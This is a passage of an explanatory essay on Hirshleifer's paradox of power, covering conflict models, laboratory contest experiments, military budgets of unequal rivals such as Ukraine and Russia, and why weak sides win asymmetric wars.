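Fighting brings a larger gain here than in a single round because land won now also supports next year's army. At m = 0.9, a side that commits a 10% larger share of its resources to fighting than its rival ends with about 2.4 times as much land. Output falls towards zero as m approaches 1, so it drops below the minimum income before the order becomes unstable. If each side in the table holds 100 units of land and needs an output of 25 to survive, neither survives once m is above about 0.86.

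*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* describes two possible outcomes when anarchy fails. One is hierarchy, and a growing lead in land looks like the start of one. The other is what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", where nobody holds resources and everyone consumes them on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

Military technology may have moved real societies across such a threshold. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe, and that such changes affect the size of political units. He doesn't estimate m for either period. In the land contest, a lead that fades at a low m grows into a larger territory at a higher one, which would explain the connection.

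### Growth outside the conflict

A richer side may also grow faster than its rival for reasons unrelated to the fighting. The effect on the division of income depends on whether the two sides fight over the gains from that growth.

Suppose that all of a side's resources come from the income it won in the last round, but the richer side invests better, so its savings grow by an extra factor g before the next round. At m = 1, the ratio of the two sides' resources at the start of each round then settles at g, for any g up to 3. A side that gets 10% more out of its savings therefore starts each round with 10% more resources but ends it with the same income as its rival. Above g = 3, the resource ratio settles at g(g − 2). For g = 5, that is a resource ratio of 15 and an income ratio of 3, so even a fivefold investment advantage in every round doesn't make the gap grow indefinitely.

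A more decisive conflict removes less of the richer side's advantage. At m = 4, two sides that start equal stay nearly equal as long as g is below 1.5. With a larger g, the poorer side starts each round too far behind to match the richer side's fighting effort, and the richer side passes the tipping point even without a large initial lead.

The richer side's resources may instead grow each year in a way its rival cannot slow, for example through immigration or discoveries that cannot be stolen. AI that speeds up its owner's AI research might be another case. The rival can still take some of each year's output, but the loss does not reduce the next year's growth. The table assumes m = 1, a poorer side that always has 100 units, and a richer side that starts with 300 and grows by 10% a year.

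| Year | Resource ratio | Poorer side's share of resources | Poorer side's share of income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 25% | 50% | 100 |
| 25 | 33 | 3.0% | 17% | 479 |
| 50 | 352 | 0.28% | 5.3% | 1,779 |
| 100 | 41,342 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 20,233 |

The poorer side's share of income is the square root of its share of resources, so the income share shrinks only about half as fast, at a little under 5% a year once the gap is large. It takes 85 years to fall below 1%. The poorer side's income still grows by about 5% a year. Its own resources stay constant and it produces nothing after the first year, so from then on its income comes from what it takes from its rival. At m = 4, its share of income would fall about four fifths as fast as its share of resources.

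The last row is somewhat doubtful. By then each unit the poorer side spends on fighting brings in 200 units of income, because the ratio formula gives even a tiny force some return. If the minimum cost of effective weapons discussed earlier had applied and had risen in step with the richer side's spending, the poorer side would have had to drop out long before.

### Shares and survival

All of these paths treat p as a share of income. A poorer side that gets a third of the income in one round also gets some in the next, so it survives however small its share becomes. If p is instead the chance of winning everything, a poorer side with a p of one third has a two-thirds chance of being eliminated in a single round.

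The difference grows when only one side has everything at stake. An empire that loses a frontier war can raise another army, but the small state on its border may be destroyed if it loses. If the small state has an even chance of surviving each war, its chance of surviving ten is one in 1,024. If its chance is one in three, its chance of surviving five is one in 243.

The two sides may be able to choose which kind of contest they have. Skaperdas gives several reasons why they should prefer to settle and divide the income according to their arms. War destroys output, and most people dislike the uncertainty of its result. It can also leave the winner with more land than its people can farm and the loser with too little.

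These reasons concern a single round. Over many rounds, rivals have a reason to fight, because the winner no longer needs an army against the loser. Suppose that two sides each have 100 units of resources that renew every round, and m = 1. Each spends 50 on arms, and a settlement gives each an income of 50. A fight would destroy a fifth of the output, so each side's expected income this round would be 40. But the winner would take over the loser's resources and could produce 200 in every later round. With an even chance of winning, each side would expect 100 per later round, compared with 50 under continued armed settlement. Two rivals that care about the future but not about risk would therefore both choose to fight, giving up 10 units now for an expected gain of 50 in every later round.

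Concern for survival might also help explain why a people would refuse a better technology. In the earlier example with 100 units each and m = 1, a side that became four times as productive saw its share fall to a third. If the sides divide income every round, the technology is still worth having. With A = 1, the more productive side earns 83 in each round, whereas without the technology each side's income would fall to 50, then 25, and so on. In a fight to the finish, however, the technology lowers the side's chance of survival from one half to one third, so a people that puts survival first might refuse it.

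A similar pattern appears in the theory of history that Skaperdas cites from the Arab historian Ibn Khaldun. Barbarians with few skills other than warfare conquer a settled and productive region. They become civilised and soft, and a new wave of warriors from the steppes conquers them. The poor side wins repeatedly, but its advantage does not last, because ruling a productive region changes the conquerors' skills.

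### Looking more than one round ahead

Hirshleifer's contestants choose as if there were no later rounds. Foresight can make them more peaceful. Suppose two sides with 100 units each fight twice at m = 1. After the first round, each side consumes half of its income and saves the other half as its resources for the second. Each cares equally about consumption in both rounds.

A side's second-round income depends only on the two sides' combined savings, as long as the ratio of their savings stays below 3. Winning a larger share in the first round therefore does not raise its income in the second, while producing more raises both sides' incomes. Each side's payoff is half of its first-round income plus an eighth of the first-round pool. In equilibrium, each side puts 40 units into fighting in the first round instead of 50, and earns 60 instead of 50.

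Near a tipping point, for example at m = 4 and a resource ratio of 2.2, a 1% larger lead in resources brings a lead in income about 1.8% larger. This gives a richer side that looks ahead an added reason to press its rival now.

Economists have also built models in which the contestants do not divide their own production, and in many of these the leader tries harder and the laggard gives up. In the unpublished paper *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) called the question of who tries harder the "Avis Question", after the car-rental company that advertised itself as the number two that tries harder. In his model, two players compete for shares of a fixed benefit, as two firms might compete for a market. A player can be ahead, level or behind, and effort raises the chance of moving up or of not being overtaken.

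In the last period the leader and the follower try equally hard, because the follower can gain exactly as much as the leader can lose. This resembles the equal fighting efforts in Hirshleifer's single round. In every earlier period the leader tries harder. Both players try hardest when they are level, so a follower who catches up will have to exert more effort in the next period, which makes catching up less attractive. A leader who stays ahead avoids that extra effort. Over a long game, one side should therefore be ahead most of the time.

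Rasmusen reviewed papers that reached the opposite answer, in which the follower tries harder and the lead alternates. He thought an answer for one particular model was useless unless it showed a convincing reason. His own reason, the cost of future effort, doesn't depend on the leader being rich, since his players have no budgets and neither has any output for the other to take.

Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, derived a similar result with the ratio formula itself. Two equal players compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two rounds. At m = 1, each would spend 25 in a deciding third round and have an even chance of the prize, so reaching that round is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to either player. In the second round, the leader (the player who won the first) gains 100 − 25 = 75 by winning rather than losing, while the laggard gains only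 25. The leader spends about 14 and the laggard about 5, and the leader wins the round three times out of four.

The players' strength has not changed, but the laggard gives up because winning the round would only lead to another hard fight. When Mago and colleagues ran this contest in a laboratory, participants spent much more than the theory predicts, but their effort followed the predicted pattern. The researchers found no sign that winning a round raised people's confidence beyond what the prizes explain.

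A payment for each round won weakens the effect. With a payment of 25, the leader spends about 1.7 times as much as the laggard in the second round, instead of three times. The two sides spend the same amount when the payment equals m/(2 − m) times the final prize, which means a payment of 25 at m = 0.4 and 100 at m = 1. This explains much of the difference between these contests and Hirshleifer's, in which contestants collect income at the end of every round and there is no final prize. A side that is behind in his contests can still gain something in the current round, whatever happens later.

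### Power as something that accumulates

In Hirshleifer's model fighting effort is gone when the round is over. Armies, political connections and reputations often last longer. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, treats power as an asset that families or groups build up and pass on. Each generation inherits a stock of power, which wears down unless someone maintains it, and invests in more at a cost that rises ever more steeply. The generations then compete for a prize that comes from outside. Their chances depend on the differences between their stocks:

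p₁/p₂ = e^(λ(x₁ − x₂))

Here x is a side's stock of power and λ measures how much power affects the outcome, as k did in the difference formula above. In Papazyan's model, players live for one period and do not look ahead, but he reports that moderately patient players would behave in much the same way.

With this formula, an extra unit of power raises a player's chance of winning by λp(1 − p). If λ = 1, the gain is 0.25 for each of two equal rivals and 0.09 for each side at odds of 9 to 1. Suppose that maintaining a stock of power is worthwhile only if an extra unit adds at least 0.15. Two equal rivals will then keep building up their power in step, which Papazyan calls the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. At odds of 9 to 1, neither side finds upkeep worthwhile, and the weaker side runs out of power first. This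 discouragement effect also makes the winner lazy.

The balance breaks down with more players. Ten equal families each have a one in ten chance of winning, and an extra unit of power adds only 0.09 to any family's chance, so none maintains its stock. But if one family has reached a chance of one half, an extra unit adds 0.25 to its chance and about 0.05 to each of the others', so it builds up power while they decline. Papazyan's main result is that equality always becomes unstable once a society is large enough, and only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies remain stable. He thinks this explains the "Iron Law of Oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that power in large groups always falls into the hands of a few. He concludes that present trends towards concentrated power "will not self-correct". The paper proposes a mechanism for those trends but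 does not test it against data.

Much of the contrast with Hirshleifer comes from the contest success function. Suppose that two sides fight with 10 and 90 units. Under the ratio formula at m = 1, one more unit raises the weaker side's chance of winning nine times as much as it would raise the stronger side's. Under the difference formula, one more unit raises either side's chance by the same amount, which is almost nothing when the gap is large. In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, an earlier version of his paper, Papazyan (2024) named the difference formula and rising investment costs as the two assumptions that drive his results. In the later paper, he says that other formulas also work under mild conditions. But his argument still requires incentives to be strongest between close rivals, whereas under the ratio formula at m = 1 an extra unit is worth more to a side the further it falls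 behind.

The source of the prize also matters. In Papazyan's model, a powerful family gives up no production when it invests in power, and a weak family cannot take a rich rival's output because there is none, so neither of Hirshleifer's reasons for the poor to fight harder applies. Papazyan is working on a version in which players can also accumulate productive capital.

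## Laboratory tests

Economists have tested Hirshleifer's model in the laboratory since the 1990s, and he co-authored the earliest test. An experimenter can give one player more resources than another, fix the formula that divides the winnings, and record exactly how much each player spends on fighting. All three are hard to measure outside the laboratory.

### The first test of the paradox

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reported 24 experiments with 279 participants. Players met in pairs, and each divided an endowment between production, which went into a common pool, and fighting, which determined that player's share of the pool. The design follows Hirshleifer's model almost exactly. The researchers used two values of decisiveness. Some players kept the same partner throughout, while others met a randomly chosen partner in each round.

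Players produced less and fought more when conflict was more decisive. The paradox of power also appeared under certain technologies of conflict. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, report that the gap between the two players' incomes then became smaller than the gap between their endowments. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, summarise the results as "broad support for the qualitative predictions of the model". The support is only qualitative because tests at two values of m can show that decisiveness changes who gains, but cannot locate the point at which the richer side starts to pull ahead, which in the simplest case is m = 3.

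The researchers also compared each pair's choices with the Nash equilibrium and with the cooperative outcome, which gives the two players the largest total income. The choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium, but players tended to fight somewhat less than it predicts. This tendency was stronger among players who kept the same partner, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. If players had only needed time to work out the equilibrium, they would have moved closer to it with experience. Durham and colleagues concluded that pairs were learning to cooperate, partly because two partners' departures from the equilibrium tended to go in the same direction.

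The model suggests why such a drift could start easily. Suppose again that two sides have 200 and 100 units and m is 1, so that each fights with 75 units and earns 75. If the richer side cuts its fighting to 60, its own income falls only to 73.3, while the poorer side's rises to 91.7. If the poorer side then also cuts to 60, each earns 90, and both are better off than at the start.

This drift hardly weakens the paradox, since two players who both fight a fifth less than in equilibrium still divide the pool the same way. But it makes equal incomes weak evidence for the equilibrium. In the example, two sides that each put a single unit into fighting would also end up with equal incomes, of 149 each. Only the fighting efforts can show which outcome a pair has reached, so the researchers' comparison with the cooperative benchmark was an important part of the test.

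### Lotteries and certain victories

*Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2017) compared two extremes of decisiveness. Players had unequal resources and met repeatedly for a fixed number of rounds. In the Noisy Conflict game, a lottery picked the winner, and each player's chances depended on their relative spending on conflict. In the Decisive Conflict game, whoever spent more on conflict won, which corresponds to the limit of Hirshleifer's model as m grows without bound.

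In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) report that inequality between the players increased in the decisive game and decreased in the noisy one, as Hirshleifer predicted. The comparison does not cover intermediate values of m, such as m = 4, where moderate leads grow and very large ones shrink in the model.

### How players reach peace

A peaceful pair in the 1998 experiment could reduce its fighting but could not leave the contest. Lacomba and colleagues added that option in their 2013 experiment. Two players with equal endowments chose how much to spend on conflict. If both spent nothing, each kept the whole endowment. Otherwise, a lottery with m = 1 picked a winner, who decided how much of the loser's output to take. A player who cares only about money would take all of it, so the equilibrium is the familiar one in which each player spends half the endowment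 on fighting.

The researchers called this game Total Conquest. Seventy-six people played it for twenty periods, ten with a fixed partner and ten with changing partners. Two further games let the loser destroy output, either after learning how much the winner wanted to take (Resistance) or before (Scorched Earth).

Among players who did not meet again, the possibility that losers would destroy their output could reduce fighting and raise total income. If each player has 100 units and losers always destroy everything they produced, each player's equilibrium fighting effort falls from 50 units to about 33. But only the winner's 67 units of output survive, compared with a total of 100 when nobody destroys anything. Total income therefore rises only if losers seldom carry out the threat, or if fighting falls by more than this calculation gives.

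Among fixed partners, fighting fell considerably because some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy conflict at the start. To make peace, a player had to accept being vulnerable and pass up the chance to take a defeated partner's output. A player could lose much more this way than through the small concessions possible in the earlier experiment. With 100 units each and a partner who keeps putting 50 into fighting, a player who cuts fighting from 50 to 40 loses only about 1 unit of expected income, but one who cuts it to zero loses all 50. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that Durham and her co-authors found little lasting peace because their game had no fully peaceful outcome and no stage after the fight at which a winner could show restraint.

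Equal sides may find it easier to keep the peace than unequal sides. In a bargaining experiment with players of different fighting strength, Herbst, Konrad and Morath found more conflict when power was more imbalanced. Negotiated agreements reflected the players' unequal strengths, but outcomes were most efficient when power was balanced. This result may not hold for players who differ only in resources.

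### When a larger budget means less fighting

In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on fighting, but this may only follow from how the model treats production. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) reports an experiment without production. Groups of three competed 25 times for a prize of 180 tokens, with the ratio formula at m = 1, and players kept whatever they did not spend. All players in a group had the same budget per round, either 90, 180 or 540 tokens. In equilibrium, each player spends 40 tokens whatever the budget.

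| Budget per round | Equilibrium spending | Average spending | Average as % of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 46 | 52% |
| 180 | 40 | 70 | 39% |
| 540 | 40 | 46 | 8% |

Doubling the budget from 90 to 180 raised spending by half, and tripling it to 540 brought spending back down. Both changes were statistically significant. Random mistakes could explain the rise, since a larger budget leaves more room for error, but they would have raised spending further at 540.

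The researchers suggest that a prize matters less to someone who already has a lot. To test this, they ran another treatment in which players had a budget of 180 plus a fixed payment that they could not spend on the contest. These players spent less than those with a budget of 180 alone, and about as much as those with 540.

Risk aversion can produce this pattern because greater wealth makes spending hurt less, which encourages fighting, but also reduces the benefit of winning, which discourages it. Earlier, when half of output was secure and players disliked risk, the richer side fought slightly harder. The experiment suggests that a very rich side may instead fight less hard than its poorer opponent. That would strengthen the paradox beyond what Hirshleifer derived, since his players care only about their average income. But Baik and colleagues only tested how three equally rich people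 behave when all of them get richer, and a rich player might act differently against a poor opponent.

### Overspending

In each row of the table, players on average spent more than the equilibrium amount, although the excess was not statistically significant at a budget of 540. At a budget of 180, a group of three spent about 209 tokens in total on a prize worth 180, and the average player lost about 9 tokens per round.

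Such overspending is common. Clarke and Sopher cite a 2013 review by Roman Sheremeta of thirty contest experiments, which consistently found that players spent more than the equilibrium for people indifferent to risk. In some, even the winners spent more than the prize was worth. The results of Durham and colleagues look odd by comparison, since their players fought less than the equilibrium predicts. This may be because the players built the prize themselves. Clarke and Sopher compare the design to a public-goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. People in many such games contribute more than self-interest would dictate, and in a conflict game a larger contribution to the pool means less fighting.

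Clarke and Sopher's own experiment shows that production alone does not prevent overspending. Their players divided an endowment between defence and a joint fund, to which the experimenters added one unit as a gain from trade. The two players then bargained over the fund. If they could not agree, a lottery gave all of it to one of them, with odds that depended on how much each had spent on defence. In some sessions both players had five units, and in others one had seven and the other three. Most players put more into defence than the equilibrium predicts, but they also compromised much more often than predicted, even when fighting would have earned them more on average. The researchers found signs of both risk aversion and generosity.

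Overspending affects the two sides differently when resources are unequal. If the players with seven and three units fought under the ratio formula, each would do best to put three units into defence. That is everything the poorer player has, so only the richer player can overspend. If the richer player puts in four, the odds become 57 to 43 in that player's favour, and expected incomes fall from 2.5 each to about 2.3 for the richer player and 1.7 for the poorer.

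Suppose two sides have 200 and 100 units, m = 1, and both want to spend 74% more on fighting than the equilibrium amount, as players with a budget of 180 did. The richer side spends about 130 units on fighting, but the poorer side has only 100 to spend. Their incomes are then about 40 and 30. The strong form of the paradox fails, but the weak form still holds in this example because the income ratio of 1.3 is well below the initial resource ratio of 2.

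### Producers, predators and a government

Duffy and Kim's experiment tests whether a group without a governing authority settles into the kind of stable anarchy that Hirshleifer described. It does not test the paradox directly, because all the players had the same endowment. In each of 30 rounds, ten players each chose to be a producer or a predator. Producers divided their endowment between producing and defending their output, while predators spent all of theirs on taking from producers. The instructions used neutral labels, such as "Type A" for predators.

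The parameter for the predators' effectiveness, θ, was 3.4. In equilibrium, producing and preying yield the same payoff, and both the share of people who prey and the share of a producer's time spent on defence are θ/(1 + θ), or about 77%. Two or three people out of ten are therefore producers, and they spend less than a quarter of their time producing. Each person consumes about 5% of what they could have made without predation.

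Groups came close to this bleak outcome but had trouble coordinating on it. Producers often defended themselves too little, which drew too many players into predation. The problem eased with time but did not disappear. In a few rounds of one session, everyone became a predator and there was nothing to take, a state Hirshleifer called amorphy. Most players switched between the two roles. Duffy and Kim also asked players to forecast what the others would do, and found that players generally made the best choice given their forecasts. Much of the trouble therefore lay in predicting what others would do, which Nash equilibrium assumes players do correctly.

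In other sessions, an eleventh player acted as a government and set the share of time that every producer had to spend on defence. That player earned the same as a producer and so had no reason to exploit the others. Any share above 77% makes predation unprofitable, and the best available choice was 80% because shares could only be set in steps of ten percentage points. Everyone then produces and consumes 20% of their potential output, about four times as much as under anarchy. Groups with a government reached their equilibrium faster and more reliably. Some governments tried to do better by lowering defence towards zero, without much success, since low defence makes predation profitable again.

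### Small stakes and fresh starts

Participants in the budget experiment earned an average of £13.41 for about an hour. The average player with a budget of 180 lost 9 tokens in a round, worth less than 30 pence, and the experimenters paid out only the average of five rounds chosen at random. People may overspend to win partly because it costs them so little. A government that overspent on its army in the same proportion would feel the cost, although it might also have stronger reasons to want victory.

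Players also usually get new resources each round. Baik and colleagues gave everyone a new budget each round, and Clarke and Sopher drew lots at the start of each period to decide which player got seven units. A player who loses everything in one round can fight again in the next, which removes the fear of ruin. Where lots decide who is richer, the chance of swapping places could also encourage generosity towards the poorer player. These experiments therefore test how resources and decisiveness affect a single round of conflict, but not whether a weak side survives a long series of them. Baik and colleagues mention an experiment by Price and Sheremeta in which people fought harder when they received the budget for 20 rounds at the start than when they received a smaller one each round, so the refills affect behaviour.

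Counting participants can also overstate the amount of evidence. When partners change every round, one person's behaviour can affect everyone in the session, so Baik and colleagues count such a session as a single independent observation. By that standard, the 279 participants in the 1998 study provide far fewer than 279 independent observations.

*Ruling the Roost* (2024) comes closer to a contest in which an advantage can grow. Six players competed repeatedly for prizes called chickens. In one version, patronage allowed earlier winnings to help a player win again, and the top player won almost half of the chickens on average while the bottom player won 2%. Without patronage, a win made further wins less likely, and the top and bottom players won 20% and 13%, where an equal share would be 17%. Similar groups of players thus ended up with either a dominant leader or near-equality, depending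 on whether winnings could add to future strength. Even with patronage, inequality was less extreme than the theory predicted.

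## Wars, military budgets and politics

Two of Hirshleifer's predictions can be roughly tested outside the laboratory. Poorer sides should put a larger share of their resources into fighting than richer ones, and do better against their rivals than their resources alone would suggest.

### Military budgets of unequal rivals

Military spending as a percentage of GDP is the closest available measure of the share of its resources a state puts into fighting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that Ukraine's military spending in 2025 was about $84 billion, or 40% of GDP, and Russia's was about $190 billion, or 7.5%. By these figures, Russia's economy is about 12 times the size of Ukraine's, but its military spending is only 2.3 times as large.

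The table compares this pair with three others, using the same 2025 figures. The last column gives the spending ratio the model predicts at m = 1.

| Poorer side, richer side | Ratio of GDPs | Military share of GDP (poorer, richer) | Ratio of military spending | Ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Russia | 12 | 40%, 7.5% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Pakistan, India | 10 | 2.9%, 2.3% | 7.7 | 2.3 |
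| Taiwan, China | 23 | 2.1%, 1.7% | 18 | 3.9 |
| Iran, Israel | 1.8 | 2.1%, 7.8% | 6.5 | 1 |

The poorer side spends a larger share of its GDP in three of the four pairs, but only Ukraine and Russia come close to the model's ratio. In the model, the poorer side spends everything it has when the richer side's GDP is 12 times its own, but even Ukraine spends only 40%.

Some of the misfit comes from treating each pair in isolation. China also arms against the United States, and India against China, so only part of either budget is aimed at the smaller neighbour. Taiwan hopes for American help. President Trump has called on it to spend 10% of its GDP on the military, which would bring the ratio down to the model's 3.9. Iran pays for some of its missiles and drones with oil revenue that does not appear in its official military budget.

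Poverty alone did not make Ukraine spend so much. In 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine spent 3.7% of its GDP on the military and Russia 5.4%. USAFacts' *Military Burden (Military Expenditure / GDP)* gives 3.4% for Ukraine and 3.8% for Russia in 2019. Ukraine, the poorer side, therefore spent a smaller share of its GDP than Russia until the full-scale invasion of 2022 put most of what it had at risk, whereas in the model everything is at risk from the start.

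North and South Korea have faced each other across an armistice line since 1953, and the North's economy is far smaller. SIPRI leaves North Korea out of its totals, so the figures here come from American government estimates. The State Department estimated that from 2007 to 2017 the North's military spending was 13.4% to 23.3% of its GDP and about a tenth of the South's in dollars, according to Kazinform's *N. Korea ranks №1 in military spending as percentage of GDP*. A copy of the CIA's World Factbook kept by PRIA Technologies gives 20% to 30% of GDP for 2010 to 2020. In a later report, the State Department estimated that the North might spend up to a quarter as much as the South, according to Hwang, a reporter for Asia Economy.

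Even the lowest of these shares is about five times the 2.6% of GDP that South Korea spent in 2025. The estimates imply that the South spends between four and ten times as much as the North. At m = 1, the model gives a ratio of 6 if the South's economy is 50 times as large as the North's and 9 if it is 100 times as large. The fit is fair, but the size of the North's economy is so uncertain that a wide range of models would fit.

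North Korea's own figure for defence is instead a share of state spending. The government assigned 15.8% of its 2026 budget to defence, according to the Korea Herald's *North Korea plans over 5% budget increase, largest rise in years*, but it has not published the size of the budget since the early 2000s.

South Korea can respond to all this without much strain. Its defence budget for next year is 7.3% larger than this year's (Park 2026, *Seoul passes record $55B defense budget amid North Korea threats, OPCON push*). The increase alone is about $3.7 billion, roughly what the State Department estimated North Korea spent on its entire military in an average year.

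### Aid, conscripts and income from outside

Ukraine's military spending, at 40% of GDP, overstates what the country pays for itself. In 2025 its partners provided $52.2 billion to support its state budget, equal to 62% of its military spending. If every dollar of that support freed a dollar for the army, Ukraine's own contribution was about $32 billion, or 15% of GDP. Even this lowest plausible figure is twice Russia's share.

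The $84 billion understates the effort on Ukraine's side of the war, because SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending and leaves out the value of weapons that donors gave from their own stocks.

In the model, aid acts like extra resources, which raise the poorer side's share once it has used up its own. With GDPs as unequal as Russia's and Ukraine's, and m = 1, an extra $52 billion would raise the poorer side's share of income from about 28% to 31%. The largest part of the 2025 support was $37.9 billion in loans, which the lenders plan to recover from interest on frozen Russian assets. Ukraine's allies are therefore taking some of Russia's income for Ukraine by means other than fighting.

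Outsiders do not always help the weaker side. *Conflict persistence and the role of third-party interventions* (Chang, Sanders and Walia, 2010) reviews models in which an outside power changes the cost or effectiveness of one side's arms. An intervener that follows its own interest may prop up a government or encourage a rebellion, and sanctions that are too weak can hurt the side they were meant to help.

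Conscription distorts the comparison in the other direction. A budget includes a conscript's pay but not what he could have produced as a civilian. According to a copy of the CIA Factbook on IndexMundi, North Korean men serve 10 years, reportedly cut to 8 in 2021, and South Korean men served 21 to 24 months. That is about a fifth of a 45-year working life for a Northern man and about 4% for a Southern one. Since R in Hirshleifer's model can stand for time as well as money, the North's commitment is probably larger than its budget suggests, unless its soldiers spend much of their service on farms and building sites.

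North Korea also earns money from its fighting effort, whereas in the model such money can come only from the rival. The Korea Times' *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says* (2026) reports an estimate by a think tank run by South Korea's intelligence service that arms exports to Russia since August 2023 and troop deployments since October 2024 were worth about $11 billion by late 2025. Averaged over that period, this is more per year than the State Department's estimate of the North's average annual military spending. The think tank describes the income as a temporary windfall.

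South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, told parliament that his forces still have the upper hand in conventional arms but that North Korea is closing the gap in science and technology (Park 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*). If he is right, the weaker side is gaining militarily, but not by taking income from South Korea, so this is a different process from the one Hirshleifer described.

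### Unequal wars since 1800

Whether weaker sides gain ground is harder to test, because no published accounts show how two enemies divided their joint income. The best substitute is the record of who won. *How the Weak Win Wars*, a 2001 study by the political scientist Arreguín-Toft, covers about 170 unequal wars between 1800 and 1998. Most come from the Correlates of War project, a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

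Arreguín-Toft measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted the war as unequal if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure. The stronger side's original figure therefore had to be at least ten times the weaker side's.

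The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and it won more often in later periods. Stalemates and unfinished wars count as defeats for the strong side, which raises the weaker side's share. That choice suits Hirshleifer's claim reasonably well, since he was interested in weak sides that hold their own as well as those that win outright.

If chances of winning were proportional to power, a side with a tenth of its rival's power would win 9% of the time, well below the weaker side's 30% win rate. But the measure of power multiplies population by soldiers, which exaggerates differences in size. A country with 3.2 times its rival's population and 3.2 times its soldiers has ten times its power. If chances were proportional to size instead, the smaller country would win 24% of the time. By that comparison, the paradox barely shows at the ten-to-one threshold, although it would be plain in more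 lopsided wars.

The data also don't include the share of its resources that each side committed, which is central to Hirshleifer's explanation. Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is strategy. He divided strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which aim to break the enemy's will. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly through attacks on civilians.

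| Strategies | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct or both indirect | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| One direct, one indirect | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

Arreguín-Toft argued that when the weaker side answers a direct attack with an indirect strategy, it deflects the stronger side's advantage and prolongs the war until the stronger side's public or elites lose patience. Wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies rose from about 6% of unequal wars in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950. He offered this as the reason weak sides have been winning more often.

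His percentages for the four half-centuries imply that the 63% rests on only about 22 wars with opposite strategies, of which the weaker side won about 14. That is close enough to half that chance could easily account for the difference.

The exact figure matters because, in the model, the poorer side's chances never exceed one half if both sides fight equally well for the same income, whatever the value of m. A true rate of 63% would therefore require another cause, such as greater skill at this kind of war or a stronger wish to win. A true rate of 50% would fit the strong form, but only in conflicts of low decisiveness. Against a rival with ten times the resources, the poorer side has an even chance only if m is about 0.2 or less.

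### Vietnam and the question of stakes

Hirshleifer's best-known example was Vietnam. By Arreguín-Toft's count, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers in 1965, about ten times North Vietnam's 19 million and 256,000. His measure of relative power, which multiplies population by soldiers and halves the stronger side's total, gives a ratio of 53 to 1 with allies included. The United States withdrew in 1973 without securing its main aim, an independent, noncommunist South Vietnam.

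A side with a tenth of its rival's resources has a 30% chance of winning at m = 1 and about a 6% chance at m = 4, so a single victory is not enough to tell which value applies.

The model also may not apply to this war. In the model, the poor side fights hard partly because it can take its rich rival's output, but North Vietnam could take nothing that Americans produced. The two were fighting over control of South Vietnam, which is closer to a contest over an outside prize. In that kind of contest, wealth stops mattering once each side can afford to spend a quarter of the prize's value.

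The political scientist Andrew Mack offered a different explanation in his 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. The weak side in a small war must win to ensure its survival. Because a strong state fighting far from home does not face that risk, its leaders are politically vulnerable. If the war goes badly or drags on, the public or rival elites push them to withdraw, even though the army could keep fighting. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in 1966 that the United States did not aim to overthrow the government of North Vietnam, which fits this account well.

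Mack's idea fits into a contest model if the two sides value the prize differently. Suppose they fight over an outside prize at m = 1, and one side values it four times as much as the other. In equilibrium each side's effort is proportional to the value it places on the prize, so the side that cares more exerts four times as much effort and wins 80% of the time.

Chang and colleagues describe a model by Gershenson and Grossman that gives a reason for poor groups to care more about political control. In the model, groups with more education and skill value control less because they have better alternatives to ruling the country, such as emigrating. If that is generally true, poor groups also tend to have more at stake, which makes it harder to tell whether poverty or high stakes makes them fight.

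Both explanations predict that a poorer side will commit a larger share of its resources and do better than expected for its size. Three kinds of evidence could distinguish between them.

- The absolute effort of the richer side. With additive production and equal skill, the richer side in Hirshleifer's model never puts in less than the poorer one. Mack's strong state may well do so. This calls for data on what each side committed to the particular war, and not only on what it had.
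- Wars between neighbours over land that both need. Here the stronger side also has a great deal to lose, so Mack would expect the weaker side's advantage to disappear. Hirshleifer would expect it to remain.
- The amount that the weaker side can seize. Hirshleifer's poor side fights harder when its rival's output is within reach, and Mack's has no reason to.

The war in Ukraine is ambiguous evidence on the second of these. Russia is fighting next door and has accepted a heavy military burden, 20% of government spending in 2025, but only Ukraine's survival is at stake.

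Arreguín-Toft raised three objections to Mack. First, strong states often act as if much were at stake in a small war, as Britain did in South Africa when it tied the fate of its empire to the sea route to India. Second, Mack's argument does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, before political pressure has time to build. Third, if power determines stakes, the weaker side's success rate should have stayed the same among wars with similar gaps in power, but it rose over two centuries. The last objection is not decisive, because the stakes may have changed for reasons other than power. Arreguín-Toft mentions the argument that nationalism after the Second World War made colonised peoples more willing to die for independence.

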